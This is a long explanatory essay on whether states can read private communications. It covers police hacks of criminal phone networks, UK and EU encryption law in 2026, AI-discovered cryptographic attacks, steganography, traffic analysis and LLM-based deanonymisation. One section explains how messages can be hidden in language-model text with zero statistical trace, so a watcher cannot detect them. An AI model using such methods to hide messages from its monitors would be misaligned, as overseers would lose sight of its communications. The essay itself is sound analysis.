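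The strongest evidence that police can get around end-to-end encryption comes from two operations against criminal phone networks. One targeted EncroChat, which sold modified phones with encrypted messaging to about 60,000 users for well over £1,000 a year. British police believed that virtually all of its British customers were criminals. French investigators traced its servers to northern France and in the spring of 2020 used them to install software on the phones that copied messages before they were encrypted or after they were decrypted. For more than two months, until the company noticed, police in several countries read conversations about drug shipments and planned murders. By June 2023 Europol had counted 6,558 arrests from the operation.

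In the second operation, the FBI ran the network itself. After the FBI shut down another supplier in 2018, an informant who was developing a new encrypted phone called Anom offered it to the Bureau. The developers secretly attached a key to every message, which allowed police to decrypt a copy. Informants and unwitting criminals then sold about 12,000 of the phones in more than 100 countries. By the time police revealed the operation in June 2021, they had collected 27 million messages and made over 800 arrests. The design was technically close to key escrow, but it exposed only Anom's customers to the risk.

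In these operations, police copied the messages of thousands of people without individual suspicion, which is closer to mass surveillance than an ordinary wiretap is. This worked because the base rate of criminal activity among the customers was so high that almost any conversation was worth reading. Three friends using an ordinary messaging app to plan an attack would be hidden among billions of innocent users, and police could not install software on all of those phones to find them.

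### The law at the start of December 2026

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary order a company to keep the technical ability to help investigators, and the company may not reveal the order. Early in 2025 journalists reported that Apple had received one concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's online backups and photos only on the user's own devices. Without this setting, Apple holds the keys and can comply with a warrant. The order would have covered users worldwide, according to court documents mentioned in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users.

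In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. According to the *Financial Times*, the government issued a new order weeks later that applied only to British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026. In their judgment of 19 November, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) set out this history and rejected the government's claim that it could not safely confirm the order's existence. As *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains, they kept the order's content secret and have not yet considered whether it is lawful. They will probably do so in the first half of 2027.

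The government says that Apple has helped the police for years and that the order "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This fairly describes the standard setting, under which Apple is in effect its own escrow agent. The order is new because it treats a company's decision to stop holding keys as something the state may forbid. TechRadar's *A victory for privacy* reports that iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted in Britain, so the order does not affect messages in transit.

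The European Union has been arguing about message scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to search for child abuse images and for adults grooming children. Mondaq's *Chat Control* describes how the proposal was narrowed. The European Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from its version in 2023, and in 2025 Denmark, which was chairing the talks among national governments, suggested removing compulsory orders. A separate temporary law that let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages lapsed in April 2026, after the Parliament refused by a single vote to extend it. The governments revived it in July through what *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* calls a procedural trick. The revived law expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and runs until April 2028, according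 to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to keep that exclusion in the permanent law, but a leaked document has put it in doubt. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that Ireland, which now chairs the governments' talks, had suggested that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The Parliament instead wants compulsory searches limited to suspects. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but an agreement by then looked far from certain.

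Britain may put scanning software on phones by another route. In June 2026 the government gave Apple and Google three months to stop under-18s from viewing, taking or sharing nude pictures on their devices. PetaPixel's *UK Plans World-First Law* (2026) reports that when the deadline passed, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said the companies' plans were not enough and the government would legislate. John Nash, a Conservative peer, and Jess Phillips, a Labour MP, want to go further and require every phone, including those of adults, to have filters that block images of child abuse. *Großbritannien plant verpflichtende Bildkontrolle auf Handys* reports that updates could install the filters on phones people already own.

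A filter that blurs a picture without reporting it gives the police no information, so it isn't surveillance in the ordinary sense. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, objects that the plan would therefore do nothing to bring abusers to justice, but it also fears that a later government could use the same software for wider surveillance. That fear is reasonable, because once every phone has to inspect every picture, adding a report to the police is a much smaller technical and political step than introducing scanning.

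India can require large messaging services to identify who first sent a message, and China requires companies to help the authorities with decryption. In the United States, a children's safety bill before Congress in June 2026 would have required platforms to "address" a list of harms. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt that the bill's protection for encryption was incomplete, because a company cannot address harms in messages it cannot read.

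AI assistants could make some of these disputes less important. Google, Apple and Microsoft are building assistants into their operating systems that can read what is on the screen, including messages that an app has just decrypted. Signal has started blocking screenshots by default to keep assistants from reading its messages. Udbhav Tiwari of Signal warned that governments could demand the data assistants gather instead of breaking the encryption or hacking the phone, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying a Politico report. How easily governments could get this data depends on whether the assistant works entirely on the phone or sends what it reads to the company. If it sends the data, a copy exists outside the sender's and recipient's devices, and a court could order the company to hand it over.

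### Who would stay on a readable service

These laws all apply to companies that have something to lose in the country concerned. Encryption software is also available from volunteers and small firms abroad. In 2016 Schneier and two colleagues counted 865 products that used encryption, about two thirds of them from outside the United States. Much of this software is free, and anyone can copy its code. A small group that expects the police to be able to read WhatsApp messages can use another program.

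Levy and Robinson's prediction that criminals would stay put is partly right. Many offenders are careless, and some of the terrorists who attacked Paris in November 2015 coordinated by ordinary text message. A law that opened mainstream services to the police would help them investigate crimes committed with little planning and read the phones of suspects they have already arrested. EncroChat's customers, by contrast, had left mainstream services before any law forced them to. When EncroChat collapsed, many moved to a rival called Sky ECC, which police also penetrated. After Sky closed in March 2021, the number of active users roughly tripled on Anom, another service that the police could attack.

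Drug traffickers need a communications supplier because thousands of people who hardly know each other have to use the same system. Larger groups are also more likely to make mistakes. If each member of a conspiracy independently has a 10 per cent chance of discussing it on a service that the police can read, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent in a network of fifty people, but only 27 per cent in a group of three. Members of the smaller group are also more likely to know each other well enough to agree on a safer method, or to meet and not write anything down.

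The use of unusual software might itself be a clue. Suppose that a law gave police access to every mainstream app, and that 90 per cent of the 1,000 plotters among 330 million residents then moved to software that did not comply, as did one innocent person in a thousand. Plotters would be 900 times as likely as innocent people to use such software, but only about one user in 370 would be a plotter. The clue would become weaker as more people switched for privacy.

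A government could close more of the gap in police access by acting against encryption software as well as the services. In April 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store on the government's orders. That stops most people from installing them, but copies remain on other phones and on computers abroad. To stop three people who are willing to take some trouble to get the software, the state would have to control which programs anyone can run on their own computer.

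## Whether AI can break encryption or find hidden messages

A state that cannot control which programs people run could still try to decrypt their messages mathematically, without help from a company or access to anyone's phone. Whether AI could do this depends on the cipher. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, proved that one cipher resists any analyst, however intelligent. Phones and websites use other ciphers, whose security depends on mathematical problems that experts believe but cannot prove are hard. Plotters can also hide that they are sending a message at all, and different theorems apply to that.

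### The one-time pad

Suppose Ann wants to send Ben the name of a day, SAT. They met beforehand and share a list of random numbers between 0 and 25. Ann numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, which turns SAT into 18, 0, 19. She adds the first three numbers on the list, 9, 22 and 4, subtracting 26 from any sum above 25, and sends the resulting letters, BWX. Ben subtracts the same numbers and gets SAT.

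An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can try all 17,576 possible keys on the ciphertext BWX. The key 9, 2, 10 decrypts it to SUN, and the key 15, 8, 10 decrypts it to MON. Every combination of three letters appears exactly once, and all keys are equally likely, so BWX gives her no evidence for one message over another. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio between any two messages is 1, so her beliefs about the message don't change.

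The proof assumes that the numbers are truly random, that only Ann and Ben know them, and that they never reuse any part of the list. The list must therefore be as long as all the messages they will ever send combined. Shannon proved that no cipher can give the same protection with a shorter key. If there were only 1,000 possible keys, BWX could stand for at most 1,000 three-letter combinations, and the eavesdropper could rule out more than 16,000 others.

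During the Second World War the Soviet Union violated the last assumption by printing some pages of its pads twice. Subtracting one encrypted message from another that used the same page cancels the key, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages. The decoded messages helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. Like the encryption in messaging apps, the pad does not hide that Ann wrote to Ben.

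Three friends who meet in person can easily exchange a long list in advance, but billions of people who want to write to strangers and shop online cannot. Everyday encryption therefore has to use short keys.

### Why everyday encryption is less certain

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher, can encrypt any amount of text with a key as short as 128 bits. There are 2^128 possible keys of that length, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A faster attack could put AES at risk, and nobody has proved that none exists. A general proof that short-key ciphers can be secure would also settle a famous open question in mathematics, whether every problem with an easily checked answer is easy to solve.

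Two phones that use a cipher like AES first have to agree on a key. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Hindustan Times gives the example of 7,990,271. Checking that it equals 1,009 × 7,919 takes a moment, but finding those two factors takes much longer. RSA, a widely used public-key method, relies on the same difficulty with numbers hundreds of digits long.

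The cryptographer Matthew Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key methods than against ciphers like AES. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), he explains that designers can make such ciphers as messy as they like, while a public-key method needs a tidy mathematical structure that can be reversed with a secret. People have found only a handful of suitable structures, and too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

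A large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster, would break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that most phones use. Nobody has built one that large. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson finds it plausible that fewer than 100,000 qubits, the basic components of such a machine, would be enough to break the common 2,048-bit version of RSA, about a tenth of the previous estimate. He expects elliptic-curve methods to be broken slightly sooner because their keys are shorter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore chosen post-quantum standards, which should resist both ordinary and quantum computers. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who sent something.

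### The attacks of July and September 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its language model Claude had found with little human help. The first, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), targets HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as an additional standard. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and Claude found a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had exploited. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices.

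For the smallest version of HAWK, which its designers had published as a target for attackers, the expected work of an attack fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the versions meant for real use remains impractical, but those versions would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had claimed. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its team withdrew it (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). No messages were at risk, because no product used HAWK and a signature method doesn't hide them.

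The second attack was on a weakened form of AES. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles its input in ten rounds, and Claude improved the best known attack on a version with only seven. Anthropic calculated that the new attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the old one. It still needs 2^89 operations, and the target would first have to encrypt 2^105 texts of the attacker's choosing. At a billion texts a second, encrypting them would take more than a million billion years.

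Green thought the HAWK result was much more important. Claude had combined known tools more thoroughly than human experts had, without inventing new mathematics, and an equally thorough search may find weaknesses in other public-key methods. AES has been studied intensely for 25 years, so there is less left to find. Claude made a large advance, however, against LEA, a less studied cipher. By Anthropic's preliminary account, an attack on 13 of its 24 rounds that previously needed 2^86 operations now takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still unbroken, and it has eleven more rounds because designers expect attacks to improve.

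Checking the results can be slow. Two of Anthropic's researchers took nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES attack, which Claude had found in a week. The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone could run it on the smallest version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the key.

In September Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to help factor an 896-bit RSA number. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, the work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and did not produce a faster factoring method. The standard formula for the best known method implies that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work, or about a billion years on the same chips.

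### The rumours of November

In late November people on social media began claiming that an American AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. On 29 November Weis drew attention to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of 21 cryptographers who had offered to assess such discoveries. He said the group was independent of Anthropic (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*), but many readers took his post as a hint. Elon Musk then wrote that he had heard about the RSA break "from a few people". Anthropic's share price rose by 15 per cent (Metz, *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*).

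Anthropic ended most of the speculation the next evening by publishing four papers on lattices, which had nothing to do with RSA. One described a quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* explains that, under certain assumptions about how the keys grow, the attack's running time increases much more slowly than that of earlier methods. At the key sizes in use it is much slower than those methods, and it becomes faster only at far larger sizes.

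Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the review group estimated the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations, even against the weakest versions of the standards. 2^1000 has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The group found no new attack for ordinary computers. If someone halved the exponent, as Claude had done for HAWK, the attack would still need more than 2^500 operations.

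Anthropic nevertheless said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the two standards efficient. ML-KEM's designers had assessed its security as though this regularity made no difference, because the best known attacks did not use it. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had criticised their security case in June. The new attack works only on structured lattices, so it gives that criticism some support. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

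Anthropic said it had tried and failed to extend the attack into a practical threat. The review group was more cautious, expecting others to improve the attack but not predicting how far they would get. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the group's members had little time to study the work, since Anthropic shared drafts only on 16 November. Computers have checked the proofs, but only AI models have checked that the verified statements match those in the papers. The group still advised everyone to move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer operations.

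On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that the statement did not name the systems. The agencies may have meant Anthropic's lattice papers, although they referred to several companies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's accompanying guidance still recommends the lattice standards and allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. The agency would be unlikely to allow that if it knew of a practical way to break RSA. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies endorsed the call for a faster change. The experts Geller consulted a day later for *Cybersecurity experts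 urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption.

Nothing published so far justifies the prediction by SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, that all digital cryptography would need replacing within "weeks or months, not years". But published results are incomplete, because companies show their discoveries to the government first and an intelligence agency that learned of a break would have good reason to keep it secret. Britain hid its wartime success against the German Enigma machine until the 1970s. AI can also help defenders. Metz reports that Google researchers used it to prove Signal's protocol secure, though such proofs assume that the underlying mathematical problems are hard to solve.

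### What a real break would expose

The consequences would depend on which part of the system failed.

| What fails | Messages recorded in the past | Messages sent from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Key agreement, such as elliptic curves or ML-KEM | Readable | Readable |
| The cipher itself, such as AES | Readable | Readable |
| Signatures, such as ML-DSA | Still secret | An attacker can impersonate people or forge software updates |

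Forward secrecy does not help if the key agreement is broken. Suppose an eavesdropper recorded the numbers that Ann's and Ben's phones exchanged, 17 and 10. If she later learns how to work back from 17 to Ann's secret number, she can calculate the key, even though both phones deleted it years ago.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this strategy "Harvest Now Decrypt Later", and the NSA says that America's adversaries are already following it. American agencies can do the same. Rules leaked in 2013 let the NSA keep encrypted messages for as long as they are useful to its codebreakers. Text is easy to store. A hundred billion messages a day, at a kilobyte each, would take up about 100 terabytes, which fits on a few shelves of disks.

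Switching to new encryption methods protects only messages that people send afterwards. Many services already combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both. Martin reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic.

Breaking encryption would help mass surveillance only if each break took very little computation. Suppose a machine the size of a data centre could break one key agreement in an hour. A government could use it to read an ambassador's messages. But phones using Signal make a new key agreement nearly every time a conversation changes direction, so the machine could hardly keep up with one talkative user. To read everybody's messages, an agency would need a method that broke each key agreement in a tiny fraction of a second. Even then, the agency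 would face the same low base rate as in any other search through content.

### Messages that nobody notices

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a photograph. In 1983 the American mathematician Gustavus Simmons illustrated the problem with the example of two prisoners planning an escape. A warden carries their letters and will stop any he suspects of having a hidden meaning, so openly encrypted letters would give the prisoners away.

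In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined what it means for such a scheme to be secure. Let C(x) be the probability that an innocent person sends a given item x, and S(x) the probability that someone with a hidden message sends it. Cachin measured the gap between them by their relative entropy:

D = sum over all x of C(x) × log2( C(x) / S(x) )

If D is zero, the two kinds of sender behave identically and the warden can do no better than guess. A small D limits every possible test. A warden who never accuses an innocent person misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^-D. For D = 0.01, that is 99.3 per cent, so he finds at most 0.7 per cent of hidden messages. Allowing three false alarms per million innocent items, about the rate needed for even odds in the 330-million example, barely raises this limit.

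The limit holds however intelligent the warden is, even if he knows the method, as long as he does not know the prisoners' shared secret key. It applies to a single item, and the values of D for independent items add up, so after 100 such items the warden may find as many as half the senders.

A sender who wants D to be zero has to know exactly how innocent items are distributed, and nobody knows that for photographs. A camera leaves subtle relations between neighbouring pixels, and hiding a message disturbs them. A program trained on many examples can learn to detect the disturbance, so AI should improve detection in pictures. But a language model calculates the probability of each word it writes, so the distribution of its text is known exactly. In 2022 Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed how to hide messages in such text with D equal to zero. Their result assumes that the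 warden expects to see text from that model. Someone who has never used a chatbot and suddenly sends pages of its prose may attract attention for that alone.

Even good detectors can produce mostly false alarms when hidden messages are rare. In 2001, after press reports that al-Qaeda was hiding instructions in pictures online, Niels Provos and Peter Honeyman of the University of Michigan tested two million images from the auction site eBay. Their software flagged more than 1 per cent of them. They tried a large dictionary of passwords on the flagged images and found no messages. They could have missed a message protected by a strong password, but most of the flags were presumably false alarms.

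The FBI had more success with a group of Russian spies it arrested in 2010. The spies hid messages in pictures on public websites. Agents, who were already watching them, secretly searched a home and found a 27-character password written on a piece of paper.

### The square-root law

The longer a warden watches, the more easily he can distinguish a small regular disturbance from chance. Suppose he monitors a radio channel divided into short time slots, and random noise makes his receiver click in half of them. Over a million slots he expects 500,000 clicks, with a standard deviation of 500. Ann signals to Ben by causing clicks in slots that would otherwise have been silent. If she adds 100 clicks, she raises the expected total by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The table assumes that the warden accepts one false alarm per thousand innocent channels.

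| Slots watched | Standard deviation of the clicks | Clicks Ann adds at a constant rate | Chance that the warden flags her | Clicks she could add at the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 | 100 | 0.2% | 100 |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 10,000 | 14% | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 50,000 | 1 million | almost 100% | 10,000 |

A sender with a hundred times as many places to hide signals can hide only ten times as many signals at the same risk of detection. Andrew Ker and colleagues found this square-root law in 2008 in experiments with messages hidden in images. In 2013 Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley proved a version for radio. They showed that over n uses of a noisy channel, a sender can reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to the square root of n without an observer noticing. If she sends more, either the observer detects her or the recipient cannot decode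 the message.

The radio theorem assumes that the warden knows the exact average noise level and that Ann and Ben share a secret in advance. If the warden is unsure of the noise level, Ann can hide more, because he may attribute her extra clicks to noise. Better analysis would reduce his uncertainty and bring him closer to the theorem's limit. The law for images assumes that the sender imitates innocent data imperfectly. It does not apply to a scheme in which D is zero, where hidden text can grow as fast as the innocent text around it.

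A patient watcher with good data therefore has a growing advantage over anyone who needs a busy secret channel for years, but not over a group that needs to send one short message, which gives the watcher nothing to accumulate. If the group's members have agreed on the meaning beforehand, they may not need a technical method at all. On the evening of 5 June 1944, the BBC broadcast a line from a Paul Verlaine poem to tell a French resistance network that the invasion was about to begin. No analysis of the words could have uncovered that meaning, but German intelligence had already learned it by penetrating the resistance. The German Fifteenth Army went on alert, but nobody alerted the Seventh, which was defending the beaches of Normandy.

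## What can be inferred without reading the messages

An agency that cannot decrypt a message can still draw conclusions from its metadata, a practice called traffic analysis. In the First World War, radio listeners who could not read an enemy's cipher could often locate the enemy's headquarters by noting which stations sent the most messages. Phones leave far more traces than army radios did, and computers can now combine those traces for millions of people. But most successes start from a person, place or web page that someone has already chosen to watch.

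### Who calls whom

In 2016 Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University published a test of how much telephone metadata reveals. They recruited 823 volunteers, whose phones sent them logs of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages, without the content. They first tried to find out whose numbers these were, and an automated search of Yelp, Google Places and Facebook identified about a third of them.

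Once the owner of a phone number is identified, call records show roughly what a call was about. One volunteer received a long call from a cardiology practice, spoke briefly to a medical laboratory, and called a hotline for people who use a heart monitor. Another often called a gun dealer that specialised in AR semi-automatic rifles, and spent a long time on a manufacturer's support line. The researchers inferred that the first had a heart rhythm disorder and the second owned a rifle, and public sources confirmed both. A third volunteer called a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics shop and a shop selling cannabis pipes within three weeks. These calls suggested that he was growing cannabis, but the researchers could not check this.

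Links between phones can be as revealing as links to businesses. On 14 February 2005 a lorry bomb in Beirut killed Rafic Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, and 21 other people. Investigators searched the records of phones that had been active near the scene and found eight that called only one another. These phones were first used a few weeks before the explosion and last used about two minutes before it. None was registered in a real name, but they had moved around the city together with other phones, some of them personal, and investigators identified suspects by matching the movements. An international tribunal convicted one man in his absence in 2020 and two more on appeal, mostly on this evidence.

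Those investigators knew where and when to look. If they had searched all of Lebanon in January 2005 for small groups of phones that called only one another, they would also have found building crews with company phones and couples having affairs.

### Where a phone has been

Knowing where someone was at a few moments is usually enough to single them out. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) used fifteen months of records for one and a half million mobile phone users, which gave each person's position hour by hour, to the nearest antenna. The researchers picked a few random points from one person's trail and counted how many people matched all of them. Four points singled out 95 per cent of people, and two singled out about half.

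A few points from a person's location trail can be enough to identify them, because each point rules out most of the remaining matches. Suppose each point is an antenna and an hour, and one person in 500 was near that antenna at that hour. Of 1.5 million people, about 3,000 match the first point, six match the first two, and probably only one matches all three. Identifying someone from a real trail takes slightly more points because neighbours often shop and work in the same places.

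By the researchers' formula, making the data ten times less precise still leaves people about 80 per cent as easy to single out. Larger populations also offer little protection. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that four location points would single out 93 per cent of people in a dataset of 60 million, although the lower bound is only 22 per cent.

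To put a name to a unique trail, an analyst needs to know from another source where the person was at a few moments. A dated photograph and two card payments might be enough. Knowing where the person lives and works is often enough too. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a finding that the two antennas a phone uses most could identify up to 35 per cent of users. A suspect who buys a new phone but keeps his old habits soon produces a trail that matches the old one.

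A unique trail is very useful for following a known person, but it gives almost no help in choosing whom to follow. Nearly everybody's trail is unique, so uniqueness has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of a plot.

### The shape of encrypted traffic

Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit, passes their traffic through three volunteers' computers, called relays. The first relay can see the user's address and the last can see the website, but no relay sees both. Tor also cuts the data into cells of equal size. Anyone watching the user's connection, such as the internet provider or whoever runs the first relay, can still count the cells and record their timing and direction. A long article produces a different pattern from a page with forty photographs. In website fingerprinting, the watcher opens chosen pages many times through Tor, trains a program on the resulting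 patterns, and compares other people's traffic with those patterns.

In laboratory tests, the best programs recognise more than 90 per cent of visits to the chosen pages. But the test visits usually come from an automated browser that opens one home page at a time. In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) instead trained a program on real visits, recorded at the last relay on the route, where they could see the site's name but not the visitor. Its accuracy exceeded 95 per cent for five popular sites, but fell below 80 per cent for 25 sites and below 60 per cent for 100. They concluded that monitoring more than a small set of sites is probably infeasible.

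Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, objected that this design puts the attacker at a disadvantage. Someone at the last relay learns only the name of the site, so all its pages are grouped together in the training data, however different their patterns. The researchers instead recorded their own visits to 103 specific pages at a first relay they ran, and mixed these with traffic from real users whose destinations they did not know. With ten ordinary page loads for every visit to a watched page, the best program had a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a positive predictive value of 96 per cent. The visits to watched pages still came from automated browsers, so that part of the test was close to laboratory conditions.

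The ten-to-one ratio matters more than the choice of relay. With more training data, the program still found 90 per cent of visits to watched pages and wrongly flagged about 0.2 per cent of the others. The first figure in the table is the researchers' own, and the rest are calculated from the same error rates.

| Ordinary page loads for each visit to a watched page | Share of flagged visits that are real |
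|---|---|
| 100 | 80% |
| 1,000 | about 30% |
| 10,000 | about 4% |
| 1 million | less than 0.05% |

The watcher would do better than these figures against somebody who returns to the same forum every night, because each visit gives another chance of detection. But websites change, and six months after training, the same program's sensitivity had dropped from 95 to 58 per cent. A watcher can retrain it with about 70 visits per page. Tor has also begun to split a user's traffic between two routes, so that each first relay sees only part of it. That reduced the program's sensitivity from 92 to 29 per cent. A relay with a much faster connection than the others attracts most of the traffic and can regain much of the lost sensitivity, and an internet provider still sees both routes.

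The NSA acknowledged in a 2012 presentation, later leaked, that it would never be able to identify all Tor users all the time, although its analysts could identify a very small fraction by hand. Identifying a user is much easier when there are few possible users. In December 2013 someone used Tor to email a bomb threat to Harvard University. The university could tell from its network logs who had connected to Tor shortly beforehand, without breaking Tor or recognising which websites anyone had visited. One of those students, who had wanted to avoid an exam, confessed to the FBI.

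### The topics of chatbot conversations

Chatbots usually send their answers a word or so at a time, and encryption hides the words but not their length. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded the encrypted traffic of 28 language models to see whether an eavesdropper could tell what a conversation was about. They asked each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and also asked 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to separate the two groups by the size and timing of the data packets, and for most of the models the separation was nearly perfect.

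McDonald and Bar Or also projected how this would work on a network where only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they calculated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms. This projection depends on very few observations. Their figures imply that each test included about 2,300 ordinary conversations. If the program wrongly flagged none of them, the projected share of flagged conversations that concerned money laundering was 100 per cent. One false alarm would have reduced it to less than 5 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or recommend interpreting the results conservatively.

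OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each packet. In a test on one model, this lowered the best score for identifying the topic only from 97.5 to 92.9, where 100 is perfect. So the topic still leaks to some extent, but it is weak evidence of intention, because a law student revising for an exam would ask the same questions as a money launderer.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

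Some people who plan violence write about it in public under invented names. Linking such an account to a person used to take an investigator hours, so few people had to worry about it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do it. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the names, links and other direct identifiers. One model summarised what each user had revealed in comments, such as an employer, a city or a hobby. An agent, a model that can search the web by itself, then tried to identify each user. It named 226 people (67 per cent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

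A larger test matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model extracted the personal details from each account. A program then found the hundred accounts most similar to each profile, a second model chose the most likely one, and a third checked the choice and stated its confidence. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 per cent of accepted matches were correct, the system identified 45 per cent of the people. An older statistical method, which compared attributes such as programming languages and cities, identified 0.1 per cent. The system's success rate fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. With one in ten accepted matches wrong, it identified 68 per cent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to about 27 per cent among 100 million.

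Users who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they are easier to find than most. They argue that a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about careful people, even if it finds fewer of them. That is plausible, but their claim about rare targets is weaker. From a separate test on Reddit, they calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find 9 per cent of those matches, and nine in ten of its answers would be correct. This calculation relies on 5,000 accounts that had no match, which is too few to rule out the system wrongly naming one such account in 10,000. At that error rate, only about 8 per cent of its answers would be right.

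A government may not need a model to identify an account's owner. Ball points out that someone who connects a TikTok account to a shop for a discount links it to their real identity in data that federal agencies can legally buy. A name is useful when someone has already posted something alarming. But agencies still have to decide which of many millions of accounts to investigate, and most angry posts come from people who will never hurt anyone.

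### Routines and the search for bin Laden

Analysts use the term pattern of life for the routine of a person or site, built up from many observations. Routines last long enough to be useful. According to *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, which covers 3.5 million people in 33 countries, the set of apps a person uses changes only slowly over a year. After a few months of watching a house, an analyst knows who lives there, who visits and what would be unusual.

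The search for Osama bin Laden shows how much such methods can do with a good starting point. He avoided phones after 2001, so there were no calls of his to intercept. CIA analysts reasoned that he must be sending messages through somebody. From 2002 onwards, prisoners and other sources mentioned a courier who went by the name Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, by then a prisoner of the CIA, claimed that the man had retired, and another senior prisoner denied knowing him. Others had described him as close to bin Laden, and the analysts concluded that the two men were protecting him. (The CIA and the Senate committee that investigated its interrogations disagree about whether harsh treatment helped to produce these clues.)

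American intelligence did not learn the courier's real name, Ibrahim Saeed Ahmed, until about 2007. According to later press accounts, in 2010 American eavesdroppers heard him tell an old friend that he was back with the people he had been with before. He put the battery in his phone only when he was far from home, so tracking it did not lead to the house. But that August, Pakistanis working for the CIA spotted his car in Peshawar and followed it to a large compound in Abbottabad, a garrison town north of Islamabad.

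American officials later said the compound had stood out to them. It was about eight times the size of neighbouring homes, had walls up to 18 feet high, and was worth perhaps $1 million, although Ahmed and his brother had no obvious source of money. The residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection, and the compound had no telephone or internet connection.

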